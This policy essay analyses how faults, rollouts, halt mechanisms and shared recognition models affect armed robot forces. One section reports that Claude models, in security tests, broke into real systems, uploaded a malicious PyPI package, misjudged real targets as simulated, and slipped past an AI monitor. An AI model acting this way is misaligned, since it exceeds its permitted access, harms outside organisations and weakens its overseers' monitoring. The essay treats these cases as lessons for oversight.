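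For some machines, stopping is dangerous in itself. Scharre describes eight American F-22 fighters whose computers all shut down when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The pilots nearly lost the aircraft. Nobody had discovered in testing that crossing the date line would affect the software.

### How harm grows with numbers and time

Scharre's analysis of autonomous weapons suggests a simple formula for the harm that a faulty force could do:

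harm = n × r × t

Here n is the number of machines with the fault, r is the number of people each one harms per hour, and t is the number of hours until someone stops them. Suppose a fault makes each machine attack one innocent person every ten hours on average.

| Time until someone stops the robots | People harmed by one robot | People harmed by 10,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.008 | 83 |
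| 78 minutes | 0.13 | 1,300 |
| 24 hours | 2.4 | 24,000 |

The real totals would be lower if the robots ran out of ammunition or people managed to hide. But if the fault affected the whole force, even a quick response would come too late for many victims. A single faulty robot, by contrast, would probably harm nobody in the first hour.

Scharre compares weapons whose seekers could all mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. A homing missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a target that a person has chosen. The Harpy can spend two and a half hours circling over a wide area in search of radars, but it can hit only one target. An autonomous drone with several missiles might stay in the air for 8 to 24 hours and could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

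The time t includes the time people need to understand what is going wrong. Scharre uses the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 as an example. A valve stuck open and its indicator light failed, so the operators took two hours and 20 minutes to discover the problem, even though they were in the control room and responding from the start.

Better testing reduces the number of faults but is unlikely to remove them all. According to figures Scharre cites, rigorous testing can cut errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. At that rate, the F-35 fighter, which has more than 20 million lines, would still have 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most may be harmless, but nobody can test every combination of conditions in which one might matter.

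### The Patriot shootdowns

Requiring a person to approve each shot can limit such harm, but it is a weaker safeguard when that person has little time and trusts the machine. In the first of the two Patriot shootdowns in Iraq in 2003, a battery's software misidentified the British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. A separate system for identifying friendly aircraft should have prevented this but performed badly, as it had in training exercises. The battery needed a person's approval to fire, and the operator gave it. Both of the Tornado's crew died. According to Scharre, Army investigators later criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question".

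The army then kept its Patriots on standby so that they could not fire automatically. On 2 April one battery falsely detected a ballistic missile, and the operator switched the battery to "ready" to prepare for an attack. But the battery was in automatic mode, which the operator did not know or had forgotten, so it fired at once. Its missile hit an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, explains that Patriot radars could produce false tracks like this when they operated close together and followed the same aircraft. Such a flaw appears only when several machines work side by side, so testing one robot at a time would not find it. Ding also counts a third incident, in which a Patriot's radar locked on to an American F-16 and the F-16's pilot destroyed the battery with a missile, though nobody was hurt. Including that incident raises the friendly-fire count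 from two of the Patriots' 11 engagements to three of 12.

The army's response to the first shootdown reduced the danger, since standby mode would have prevented the second if the operator had not overridden it. In a police force, thousands of operators might face the same false alarm at once, and if they had the same training, many might make the same mistake.

### AI models that attacked real systems

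A machine may also act wrongly because it is mistaken about its whole situation. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up error gave the models access to the real internet.

During a test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation, despite considerable evidence that they were real. When Anthropic replayed parts of the test with clearer signs that they were real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Another model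 stopped on its own when it realised its target was real, but in most replays it carried on.

The incident with Claude Opus 4.7 is the closest to a common-mode failure. The model identified its target as a real company but treated attacking it as part of the exercise, because the company had the same name as the fictional target. It attacked the company in four separate runs, with no coordination between them. The runs had the same model, task and faulty set-up, much as identical police robots might have the same mistaken briefing.

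Some of the attacks also went unnoticed for months. Anthropic's first search missed the earliest one, from January, and the company did not find it until August. In a later test, an AI monitor that reads other models' reasoning failed to flag the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the claim that nothing real was at stake. A regime that used similar models to control and supervise its robots could have the same problem.

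These were hacking exercises without the usual safeguards, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. The models did not hide what they did or pursue goals of their own. Newer models also did better in a simulated version of one test, where Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time and its two successors did so about 30 per cent of the time. But an armed robot would have orders to use force against somebody, and might have to work out for itself whether a crowd was part of a training exercise.

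### Civilian fleets as evidence about armed ones

Computer outages and robotaxi recalls are good evidence about how faults spread, because an update reaches a thousand machines in much the same way whether or not they are armed. They are weaker evidence about how often an armed fleet would harm people. Ding cautions that lessons from civilian accidents "may not translate" to military ones, since safety comes first in air transport, for example, while armed forces have to balance it against effectiveness. Waymo lost some fares when it stopped driving on freeways, but a regime facing an uprising might keep using faulty robots rather than have none.

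In Ding's view, many military accidents begin years before they happen, when contractors write software with too little advice from the soldiers and sailors who will use it. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A timing error made the battery's tracking less accurate the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but did not treat it as urgent because they didn't expect anyone to run the system for so long without restarting it.

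Bad displays can have the same origin. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The crew reported that the plane was descending as if to attack, while the ship's system correctly showed it climbing. The display did not show how fast altitude was changing, so the crew had to work that out themselves. During development, an engineer with combat experience had argued for displaying the rate of change, but the company overruled him.

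Ding contrasts these accidents with the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, when the US Air Force planned flights with software that its own programmers had developed in close contact with users. When the software struggled with the number of flights, the programmers fixed it within 12 hours. This is only one success, and all of Ding's cases are American. The cases make it plausible that early advice from users prevents accidents, but they do not show how many it would prevent.

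Civilians harmed by a robot police force's mistakes would often be the first to notice them. Waymo's errors came to light in a country where the company has to report safety defects to a regulator, a state can take its cars off the road, and anyone can post a video of them. People living under robot police might be too frightened to complain. If the regime already disliked the victims, its officials might leave the fault in place for months.

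## Gradual updates, test groups and halt commands

A faulty update does less harm if only a few machines are running it when someone notices the fault. In a staged rollout, the owner sends an update to a growing share of the machines and checks for problems between steps. Some faults will get through anyway, so the owner also needs a halt mechanism, which is a command or rule that stops machines or returns them to a safe state.

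### The steps of a staged rollout

For a force of 10,000 robots, a careful rollout might go as follows:

1. Engineers run the new software offline on recordings of past patrols, including ones that went wrong, and check its decisions.
2. They let it control simulated robots, which can meet fires, crowds and gunfire without endangering anyone.
3. They install it on a canary group of perhaps 100 working robots, which get the update before the rest. The name comes from the canaries that miners carried to warn them of poisonous gas.
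4. They wait for an observation period and compare the group's record with that of the other robots.
5. If they find nothing wrong, they extend the update to 10 per cent of the force, then to 50 per cent and then to all of it, with another wait at each stage.
6. If the error rate passes a limit they set beforehand, the server automatically stops sending the update.
7. Robots that already have the update return to the old version, which engineers call a rollback.

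All of these steps except simulation follow *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), a guide for software makers by the American agencies CISA and the FBI and Australia's ACSC. The agencies also advise makers to try to break their release process under controlled conditions, and to install new versions on their own staff's computers first.

A rollback works only on a machine that can still receive commands, and it brings back every flaw that the update had fixed. An attacker who could order a rollback might restore a vulnerability they already knew how to exploit. A rollback is also useless if the old version has the same fault. Waymo had this problem with closed freeway lanes, because no earlier version of its software handled them properly.

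### What CrowdStrike changed

Before the outage of July 2024, CrowdStrike's customers could choose when to install a new version of its program, but CrowdStrike sent new detection rules to everyone at once. Microsoft's certification process tested each version of the program with the rules that existed at the time, so it could not cover rules that CrowdStrike wrote later.

New rules now go first to a "canary" test group and then to successively larger "rings" of computers. After each ring, CrowdStrike waits for a "bake-in time" while it collects data on how the rules affect the computers, then either moves on to the next ring or rolls the rules back. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) reports that the company had automated this process by July 2025. Customers can set separate schedules for test machines, office computers and critical systems, or lock a machine to one version of the rules.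 The program can also detect repeated crashes and switch to a safe mode without human help.

A canary group would probably have prevented the outage, but it would have caught the fault only when CrowdStrike released the July rules. The four earlier sets of rules listed in CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024), released between 5 March and 24 April, would have passed because none of them triggered the fault. The July rules crashed computers so quickly that the first few machines would have revealed the fault. Canary groups are good at catching frequent, obvious faults like this one.

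### Rules for vehicle fleets

The rules for self-driving cars are the closest model for regulating a robot force. United Nations rules of June 2026 require manufacturers to have their safety management audited, show that their simulators and other test environments are credible, and monitor the cars' performance after release (UN News (2026)). The proposal for these rules combined virtual, track and real-world testing (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). A Chinese standard that takes effect in July 2027 will also require simulation, field and road tests (People's Daily Online's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026)).

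An older UN rule, Regulation 156, covers the updates themselves. Since July 2024 it has applied to all newly produced vehicles in the countries that use it, according to the software company itemis. A presentation by Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, lists the requirement that a vehicle can return to its previous software version if an update fails. This requirement doesn't cover an update that installs correctly and then makes the car drive worse.

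California comes closer to requiring a staged rollout. Under the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test first with a safety driver and then without one before applying to offer a commercial service. Each phase must cover at least 50,000 miles for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. The DMV can later limit a fleet's size, location or speed, or the weather in which it drives, which lets it move a company back a stage without banning it. But these stages apply to a company's entry into the market, not to each update it sends afterwards.

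### How long a canary group needs

Suppose that a fault has a probability p of harming someone per robot per day. If one robot working for one day counts as a unit-day, the chance of seeing no case in N unit-days is:

(1 − p)^N ≈ exp(−p × N)

For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case, this has to fall to 0.05, which gives:

N = ln(20) / p ≈ 3 / p

If p is 1 in 10,000, the engineers need 30,000 unit-days, which would take a canary group of 100 robots 300 days.

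| Daily chance per robot | Unit-days needed | With 100 robots | With 1,000 robots | With all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 days | 7 hours | 43 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 300 days | 30 days | 3 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 8 years | 300 days | 30 days |

A daily rate of 1 in 10,000 is low for one robot, but in a force of 10,000 it means an average of one victim a day. If the 100 robots went a month without a victim, the engineers could be fairly sure only that the rate was below about 1 in 1,000, which would still allow up to ten victims a day once the whole force had the update.

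Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones was about this rare. The 13 incidents in the spring of 2026 happened over 38 days in a fleet of 3,871 cars, or about one per 11,300 car-days. A randomly chosen test group of 100 cars would have had at most a one in three chance of even one incident in that time. The real chance was probably lower, because the incidents were clustered and a small group might have had no car near those closures.

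California's minimum mileage has the same limitation. A company that drives 50,000 miles without a particular fault can be 95 per cent sure only that the fault occurs less than about once every 17,000 miles, which is not much more than many Americans drive in a year. The state therefore also asks for a "safety case", a structured argument that the vehicle and its operation are safe, and collects data after the vehicles enter service.

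The formula also assumes that one case is enough to reveal the fault. If the old software already makes the same mistake once in 10,000 unit-days and the update doubles the rate, engineers have to distinguish the increase from chance. That takes roughly 160,000 unit-days if they accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and a 5 per cent risk of missing the change, so a canary group of 100 units would need more than four years.

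A larger test group reveals a fault sooner but exposes more people to it while the owner works out what is happening. If each robot harmed one person every ten hours, as in the earlier example, and the engineers took a day to respond, 100 robots would harm about 240 people and 1,000 would harm about 2,400. It therefore makes sense to start with a small group, which will quickly reveal a severe fault, and then enlarge it to look for rarer ones.

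### Faults that a canary group misses

Observing a test group can reveal a fault only if the robots meet the conditions that trigger it. A group that patrols a quiet district for 300 days may never see a mass protest, so its clean record would be almost no evidence of how the software treats a large, angry crowd. Engineers can simulate protests or hire people to act one out, but the test will include only what they thought of. The first realistic test may be a real protest, after every robot has the update.

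Some faults also appear only when many machines are running. In the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars overwhelmed the remote staff with requests for help. A hundred cars could not have done that, so a canary group of that size would not have revealed the problem.

A fault may also appear long after the observation period, for example because a counter overflows after a year of use. Engineers can look for simple cases by setting a robot's clock forward. They will find it much harder to detect a deliberately hidden fault, such as an instruction that stays inactive until the robot receives a particular message. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and made the cars run cleanly only during them, and a dishonest supplier could write robot software that behaves well only in the canary group. An attacker who controls the update server may not need to hide anything,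 since they could skip the stages and send their program to every robot at once.

Gradual updates also delay urgent patches, which leaves the old flaw open for longer. If 1 per cent of the force gets a patch immediately, 10 per cent after a week, half after two weeks and the rest after three, at least 90 per cent of the robots remain vulnerable for the first two weeks. During that time, attackers can study the patch to find the flaw, as CISA, the FBI and ACSC warn. The agencies leave makers to decide how much faster to release an urgent fix than a routine one.

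An outage at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects the traffic of many websites, shows how a change can bypass gradual release. On 5 December 2025, its engineers were protecting customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a common tool for building websites. They used the company's gradual release system to increase a memory limit, then noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the new limit. They switched the tool off through a different system, which sends changes to every server within seconds. Unlike the memory increase, this change looked harmless, but it caused errors on websites that accounted for about 28 per cent of the traffic Cloudflare was carrying (Cloudflare, 2025). Automatic alerts led the company to declare an incident within three minutes, but the errors lasted for about 25 minutes. A similar outage less than three weeks earlier had also begun with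 a security measure that reached the whole network.

A regime facing an uprising would have even stronger reasons to hurry. If protesters were using a flaw to stop its robots, the regime might patch them all overnight, just before they faced large crowds, when a mistake could do the most harm.

Finally, a canary group can reveal only the problems its owner measures. Crashes and lost connections are easy to count, but a wrongful arrest looks like any other arrest in a robot's log. Even a regulator that wants to measure safety may choose the wrong figures. California used to collect reports of every "disengagement", or time a car's self-driving mode was switched off. It dropped them because they included routine and precautionary interventions and, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies must now report system failures,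 hard braking and cars that get stuck, among other things. The equivalent for a police robot would be a count of injuries and wrongful detentions, and somebody outside the police would have to help decide which detentions were wrongful.

### The first test district

The people in the canary group are the first to be exposed to a faulty update. Companies usually choose the customers they least mind disappointing. On part of its network, Cloudflare now sends changes to non-paying customers first, and it updates the most critical parts more slowly. That is reasonable when the worst result for a free customer is a broken website. If a ruler reasoned the same way, the robots at the palace would get each update last, and the first tests would take place in a poor district or among a minority whose support the ruler did not need.

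Spreading the 100 robots at random across the country would be fairer. It would also be a better test, because the robots would meet more kinds of streets, weather and people. Like software companies that test on their own staff, the regime could instead start with the robots outside ministries and the homes of senior officials, whose complaints would probably reach the engineers quickly. But a security chief might prefer a single district, which human officers could seal off if something went wrong.

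The ruler also decides what counts as a fault. A regime would certainly look for refused orders and lost contact, since these threaten its control. Suppose an update makes robots quicker to use force. In the test district, people stay at home, the robots carry out more of their orders and nobody records the injuries. The regime would see this as an improvement and send the update to the whole force, so a rollout that worked as intended would still spread the harm.

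A ruler would probably still want to correct a fault that struck people at random, since indiscriminate violence can turn even supporters against a regime. *Safe Software Deployment* suggests watching social media for problems that official channels miss, but people afraid to criticise the police would not post about such problems.

### Three ways to halt a machine

A halt mechanism can be a command from outside, a limit built into the machine, or a permission that runs out.

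| Mechanism | If communications fail | Whether stopping is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Remote command | The robot never receives the order and carries on | Staff can choose the moment, but cannot check the surroundings of thousands of robots |
| On-board limit | It still works | The robot can look for a safe place, if its sensors and software are sound |
| Expiring permission | The robot stops when its time runs out | It may stop in the middle of a task, but can prepare because it knows the time in advance |

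In California, local emergency officials can declare an area closed, and a self-driving car company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave and stay out. These provisions have been in force since 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. The order goes through the company, so it depends on the company's systems and on the link to each car, which a blackout like San Francisco's can cut.

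A remote halt can also fail because of its own software. Cloudflare's engineers had switched off their testing tool with a "killswitch". They had used it successfully several times, but never on that type of rule, and it triggered a coding error that had gone unnoticed for years. A regime that had stopped only a few parked robots could not be sure what would happen if it stopped 10,000 on patrol.

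Cloudflare's review of its procedures also found that, because the company protects its internal systems with its own products, an outage could lock engineers out of the tools they needed to end it. Cloudflare has since built backup access to 18 important services, and more than 200 staff practised using it in April 2026. For robots, the lesson would be to send the halt command by a separate route, for instance to a simple receiver that can cut power to the weapon even if the main computer has crashed or an attacker controls it.

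Limits built into a robot work without a connection. A robot might be programmed not to exceed a certain speed, leave its district or fire more than a few shots without new approval. CrowdStrike's safe mode is one such limit, since the program itself reacts to repeated crashes. But a limit covers only what its designers foresaw, and it may depend on the part that has failed. A rule against shooting unarmed people does not protect them if the robot's vision model mistakes phones for guns. A physical limit, such as a small magazine, is more reliable because it works even when the robot's software is wrong.

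A switch on the machine is another local option. The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that China's new standard for cars requires a deactivation override. California gives emergency workers access to manual controls. If a faulty police robot were crushing someone, such a switch would protect them. But a switch that the public could use would also let anybody under arrest turn the robot off, so few police forces would accept it.

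A robot with an expiring permission works only while it holds a recent signed message, and it stops if no new one arrives. California's rules for self-driving cars are partly similar. Companies must renew their testing permits every two years. An order to avoid an emergency area also expires unless an official extends it, but its expiry has the opposite effect, since it lets the cars return.

Shorter permissions limit the harm robots can do after the owner stops renewing them, but make the force easier to disable. Suppose that all 10,000 robots begin attacking people, each at a rate of one person every ten hours, and that the owner immediately stops renewing their permissions. The robots could attack up to 1,000 people before they stop if each permission lasts an hour, and 24 times as many if it lasts a day. But with one-hour permissions, a two-hour network failure would stop the entire force,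 and so would anyone who could jam its radio links for that long. A ruler would therefore be tempted to choose permissions that last days or weeks. Expiring permissions give no protection against a hijacker who has stolen the key that signs the renewals.

Even with these mechanisms, switching off a robot wherever it happens to be can be dangerous. A humanoid may fall on someone, a drone has to land, and a robot holding a prisoner should let go first. UN Regulation 156, as reproduced by Glama, defines a "safe state" as an operating mode "without an unreasonable level of risk" after a failure, so a safe state does not have to be a full stop. Cloudflare's engineers now choose between three responses when a part of their system receives bad data: keep using the last good version, carry on with reduced functions, or stop. A police robot could similarly go back to its previous model, keep patrolling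 with its weapons disabled, or sit down and shut off. Disabling the weapons would often be best for civilians, because the robot could still move out of the road or call an ambulance.

### The halt command as a target

A single command that stops every robot protects civilians fastest. In the example of the attacking robots, a central command that took ten minutes to issue would limit the harm to about 170 people. If one team had to stop the robots in 20 districts one after another, at ten minutes each, the robots would attack about 1,750 people before the last district's robots stopped.

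The same command would be very valuable to anyone who wanted to disable the force. An exploit might not work on every version of the firmware, and a patch might arrive before an attacker can use it. A halt command already reaches every robot, and the owner keeps it working through each update and may test it regularly. A rebellious officer who could send it could stop the robots for the few hours that a coup needs. Under the check argument, a central halt command is therefore the most useful shared weakness a machine-enforced regime could have.

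A ruler who understood this might leave out the halt command, restrict it to a few trusted people or split it by district. Each choice would make the force harder to disable, but would also leave civilians exposed for longer when something went wrong. A hijacker would also want the force to be hard to disable, and would probably try to block the halt command first.

A stolen halt command is usually much less dangerous to civilians than a stolen command account, because it can stop the robots but not aim them. Civilians would therefore be safer if stopping the force were easier than ordering it to attack, even if this led to some false alarms. A ruler who feared a coup more than an accident would want stopping the force to be at least as hard as ordering an attack.

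## When every machine misjudges the same people

A robot force can harm people even when nobody has hacked it and its software works as designed. Every recognition model makes some mistakes, and machines that share a model tend to make them about the same people. Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers use the same algorithm or algorithms with shared components. It can lead to outcome homogenization, in which a person receives the same outcome from every decision-maker. Most of the research concerns hiring, so applying it to policing is largely an inference.

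### Five checkpoints

Suppose everyone in a city passes through five checkpoints, and each checkpoint wrongly flags 2 per cent of them as wanted. If the errors are independent, about 90.4 per cent of people (0.98⁵) pass all five without a false alarm, and the other 9.6 per cent are flagged at least once. If the checkpoints share one error, all five flag the same 2 per cent and never flag anyone else.

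| False alarms per person | People, independent errors | People, one shared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 904,000 | 980,000 |
| One | 92,000 | 0 |
| Two | 3,800 | 0 |
| Three or four | 78 | 0 |
| Five | practically nobody | 20,000 |

Independent errors and a shared error both produce 100,000 false alarms, but which is worse depends on what an alarm leads to. If the police arrest anyone with three alarms, independent errors cause 78 wrongful arrests and a shared error causes 20,000. If a robot shoots at the first alarm, independent errors kill 96,000 people and a shared error kills 20,000. A shared model is therefore more dangerous when the police treat repeated alarms as confirmation, and less dangerous when a single mistake is irreversible.

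### A measure of repeated failure

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a measure of outcome homogenization. If k decision-makers judge the same people, it is:

H = (share of people whom all k fail) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

Each f is one decision-maker's failure rate, so the denominator is the share of people whom all k would fail if their errors were independent. A value of 1 means repeated failure is no more common than chance would predict. For the five checkpoints, H is 1 with independent errors and 0.02 / 0.02⁵, or 6.25 million, with the shared error. Because the ratio becomes very large when errors are rare, readers need to consider it alongside the number of people affected.

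In experiments on credit and census data, models trained on the same examples generally misjudged the same individuals more often than models trained on separate samples. On the credit data, the two groups had almost identical average error rates, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. Sharing a ready-made base model had mixed effects. In image tests, the failures of models built on a common base overlapped less than those of models trained from scratch. Robot suppliers that start from the same public model may therefore repeat each other's mistakes less than expected.

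### Why a more accurate model can make decisions worse

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can also lower the average quality of decisions. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms then take turns in random order, each hiring its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

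The result needs two conditions:

- when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on either list is better on average than the runner-up on that list;
- the firm that chooses second does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking.

Kleinberg and Raghavan modeled two firms that each hire one person, using either their own evaluator or a shared algorithm. They proved that, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm would prefer whatever the other did, even though the two people hired would be better on average if both firms used their own evaluators. When both use the algorithm, the second firm to choose gets the runner-up from the same ranking. Its own evaluator would have given an independent opinion that might have corrected the algorithm's mistake. This happens only at some levels of algorithmic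 accuracy, since an almost perfect algorithm would leave little to correct.

The theorem does not apply directly to police forces, because they do not compete for suspects, but a second independent opinion is still valuable in policing. Suppose that human officers wrongly flag 5 per cent of people and a machine wrongly flags 2 per cent. If two independent officers must agree before an arrest, they wrongly arrest 0.25 per cent of people. If two machines that make the same errors must agree, they still wrongly arrest 2 per cent. However, requiring agreement would let more real suspects go, and officers who share a prejudice are not independent.

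### Three million job applicants

The best evidence from real decisions is a study of pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4 million applications from 3 million people to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The games measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. One of the company's models then either recommends the applicant or doesn't, and employers are unlikely to consider anyone it doesn't recommend. The company had 555 models for 1,746 positions, so many positions shared a model.

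Ten per cent of the people who applied for four positions received no recommendation. If each application had independently faced the overall average rejection rate of 41.8 per cent, the figure would have been about 3 per cent. Four per cent of those who applied for ten positions received none, although that is only about 20 people. The researchers also found more repeated rejection than chance would produce when they allowed for the different rejection rates of different positions. One likely reason is that pymetrics keeps an applicant's game results for 330 days, so a poor performance can count against them in every application they make during that time.

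The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models. Even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. But people do not apply for every job. In a simulation where applicants chose jobs related to their real choices, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected for every job below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

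The findings on race depended on how the researchers grouped the data. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants, 53.3 per cent of Asian applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants. These rates meet the American guideline that each group's rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. But in 10.6 per cent of positions, the rate for Black applicants fell significantly short of that guideline, and those positions received 25.9 per cent of Black applicants' applications. For Asian applicants the figures were 5.3 and 14.7 per cent. An audit that averages a police model's errors over a whole country could likewise miss a district where the model does badly.

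The study had no separate measure of how good the applicants were, so some people may have deserved all their rejections. The researchers compared their results with an earlier experiment that sent made-up applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, repeated rejection was as common as it would be if each company had decided independently. However, its designers had made the applications similarly attractive, which gave employers less reason to reject the same ones.

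### Wrongful matches by the police

Police face recognition provides more direct evidence, though mainly about groups. Britain's National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the software that police across the UK use to search for suspects' faces in the Police National Database. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* reports that, at a permissive setting, the false match rate was 0.04 per cent for white people, 4 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. Among Black people, it was 0.4 per cent for men and 9.9 per cent for women. Police run about 25,000 of these searches a month. The figures show that errors can fall on the same groups wherever police use the software, but they don't measure how often the same innocent person would match again.

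CBS News counted more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in the United States in recent years, in *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. In most of the recent cases where details are available, the complaint is that officers did not check the match. McConvey (2026) reports in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* that police in Jacksonville treated possible matches as grounds for arrest instead of as leads.

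Kentucky police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. He alleges in his lawsuit that the detective relied on a face match alone, against department policy. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge allowed the suit to continue in November, ruling that the constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

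ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency, gives its software more authority. It has told lawmakers that results from its face recognition app, Mobile Fortify, are "definitive" and outweigh a birth certificate, according to 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, and its co-signatories wrote that they knew of no other American police agency that treats a face match as final. Yet when officers in Oregon used the app on one detained woman, it gave two different wrong names. A shared model therefore does not always repeat the same mistake, because a new photo can change its answer. A robot force's results would fall somewhere between the two columns of the checkpoint table.

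### Second opinions, moving away and appeals

If one police officer misjudges someone, another may see the case differently. A second robot running the same model adds little new evidence, but its alarm may look like confirmation. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 people at the checkpoints is wanted, and that the machines always recognise them but also flag about 2 per cent of everyone else. After one alarm, the chance that the person is wanted is only about 0.5 per cent. Five independent alarms would raise it to more than 99.99 per cent, but if the machines all share the same error, five alarms leave it at 0.5 per cent. An official who treated those alarms as independent would be almost certain that the person was wanted, despite a 99.5 per cent chance of a mistake.

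Moving to another city does not help a person whom robots misidentify if the robots there run the same model. Distance did not protect a Tennessee woman who spent six months in jail after a false facial recognition match. Her complaint says that police in North Dakota relied on the match without other evidence (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). Human police also share wanted lists, but an officer in another state can decide that a person does not look like the photograph.

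An appeal helps only if it brings in something new. Osorio had evidence of where he had been, and prosecutors were willing to consider it. If an appeals office ran the same picture through the same model, it would usually get the same answer. Someone who is wrongly flagged may also not know which feature caused the error, and so has less chance of avoiding it than someone who designs clothing to fool the model.

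### Is it worse to misjudge the same people?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 theorem. Their main point is that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether firms use one algorithm or many. Even if two firms use the same list, one can still hire the other's second choice. They also doubt that the same people would lose every year, because a good algorithm responds to new qualifications and recent work.

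They allow an exception when firms hire everyone who scores above a fixed threshold, because more people then find work if the algorithms differ. Robots that stop anyone above a fixed score resemble this exception, but being chosen is now the harm, so more varied models would stop more innocent people at least once. If the regime had a fixed number of prison cells and always filled them, the main argument would apply again, and the model would affect who went to prison but not how many. The argument about change over time applies less well to policing, since people can gain a qualification much more easily than they can change their faces.

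*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also supports the sceptics, concluding that monoculture does not seem to be a serious risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models. But overall welfare is a total, so it can be high even when a few people bear most of the losses.

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman, two of the critics whom Hedden and Raghavan answer, object to that concentration. In their view, an employer who hires only people who like puns is arbitrary, but that alone does not wrong the others, because nobody has a general right to sensible hiring decisions. It becomes wrong when the same rule shuts a person out of much of an important area of life. Exclusion on that scale needs a justification, but an arbitrary rule has none, and even a useful rule may not justify so much harm.

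Their account needs a change before it fits the police. A private employer may not owe applicants a good reason for rejecting them, but a state owes one to anyone it locks up, so even one arbitrary arrest is wrong. Using the same model everywhere adds a further wrong, because the person it misjudges cannot escape it. Their remedy is to choose at random between equally good models, so that a qualified applicant whom one model rejects gets a chance with another. At the checkpoints, however, this would spread false alarms from 20,000 people to as many as 96,000. Requiring two different models to flag the same person would protect people better, although the models' errors would probably overlap.

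### Auditing and correcting one system

Hedden and Raghavan also suggest that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when outcomes depend on one algorithm. British policing partly supports this. One laboratory test revealed the bias in software that forces across the country used, and one replacement could correct it for all of them much faster than retraining thousands of officers would. The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias and planned to test it in early 2026, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database (Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*).

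However, an audit that checked only group averages could approve a model that failed the same few people every time. In the 2022 experiments on census data, Bommasani and colleagues found little homogenization when they compared racial groups but more when they followed individuals. Finding the people a model repeatedly fails requires records that link each person's encounters across the whole force, which a police state would have but would have little reason to share.

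Correcting the model also does not undo its past decisions. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes a wrongly arrested man whose police report remained after a judge ordered the case expunged. Robots that used such a report as evidence could keep flagging him as a suspect even after an update fixed the original error.

The owner of a biased system does not always want it corrected. British police forces successfully lobbied to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The ICO, the data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it learned of the bias only in late November 2025, despite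 regular contact with the Home Office and police.

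## Building in a way to stop the force

If a regime does not want to correct its robots, someone else needs a way to stop them. An accidental flaw may provide one, but nobody can choose who finds the flaw or how long it lasts. A country could instead design the force so that people outside the executive (the part of government that commands the police and the army) can stop it.

### The argument for a stop key

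The simplest version is a stop key, a secret signing key that can authorise only an order to halt. Every robot would check the order's signature and then go into a safe state. The key's holders might include the supreme court, the opposition in parliament and a foreign government that guarantees the constitution.

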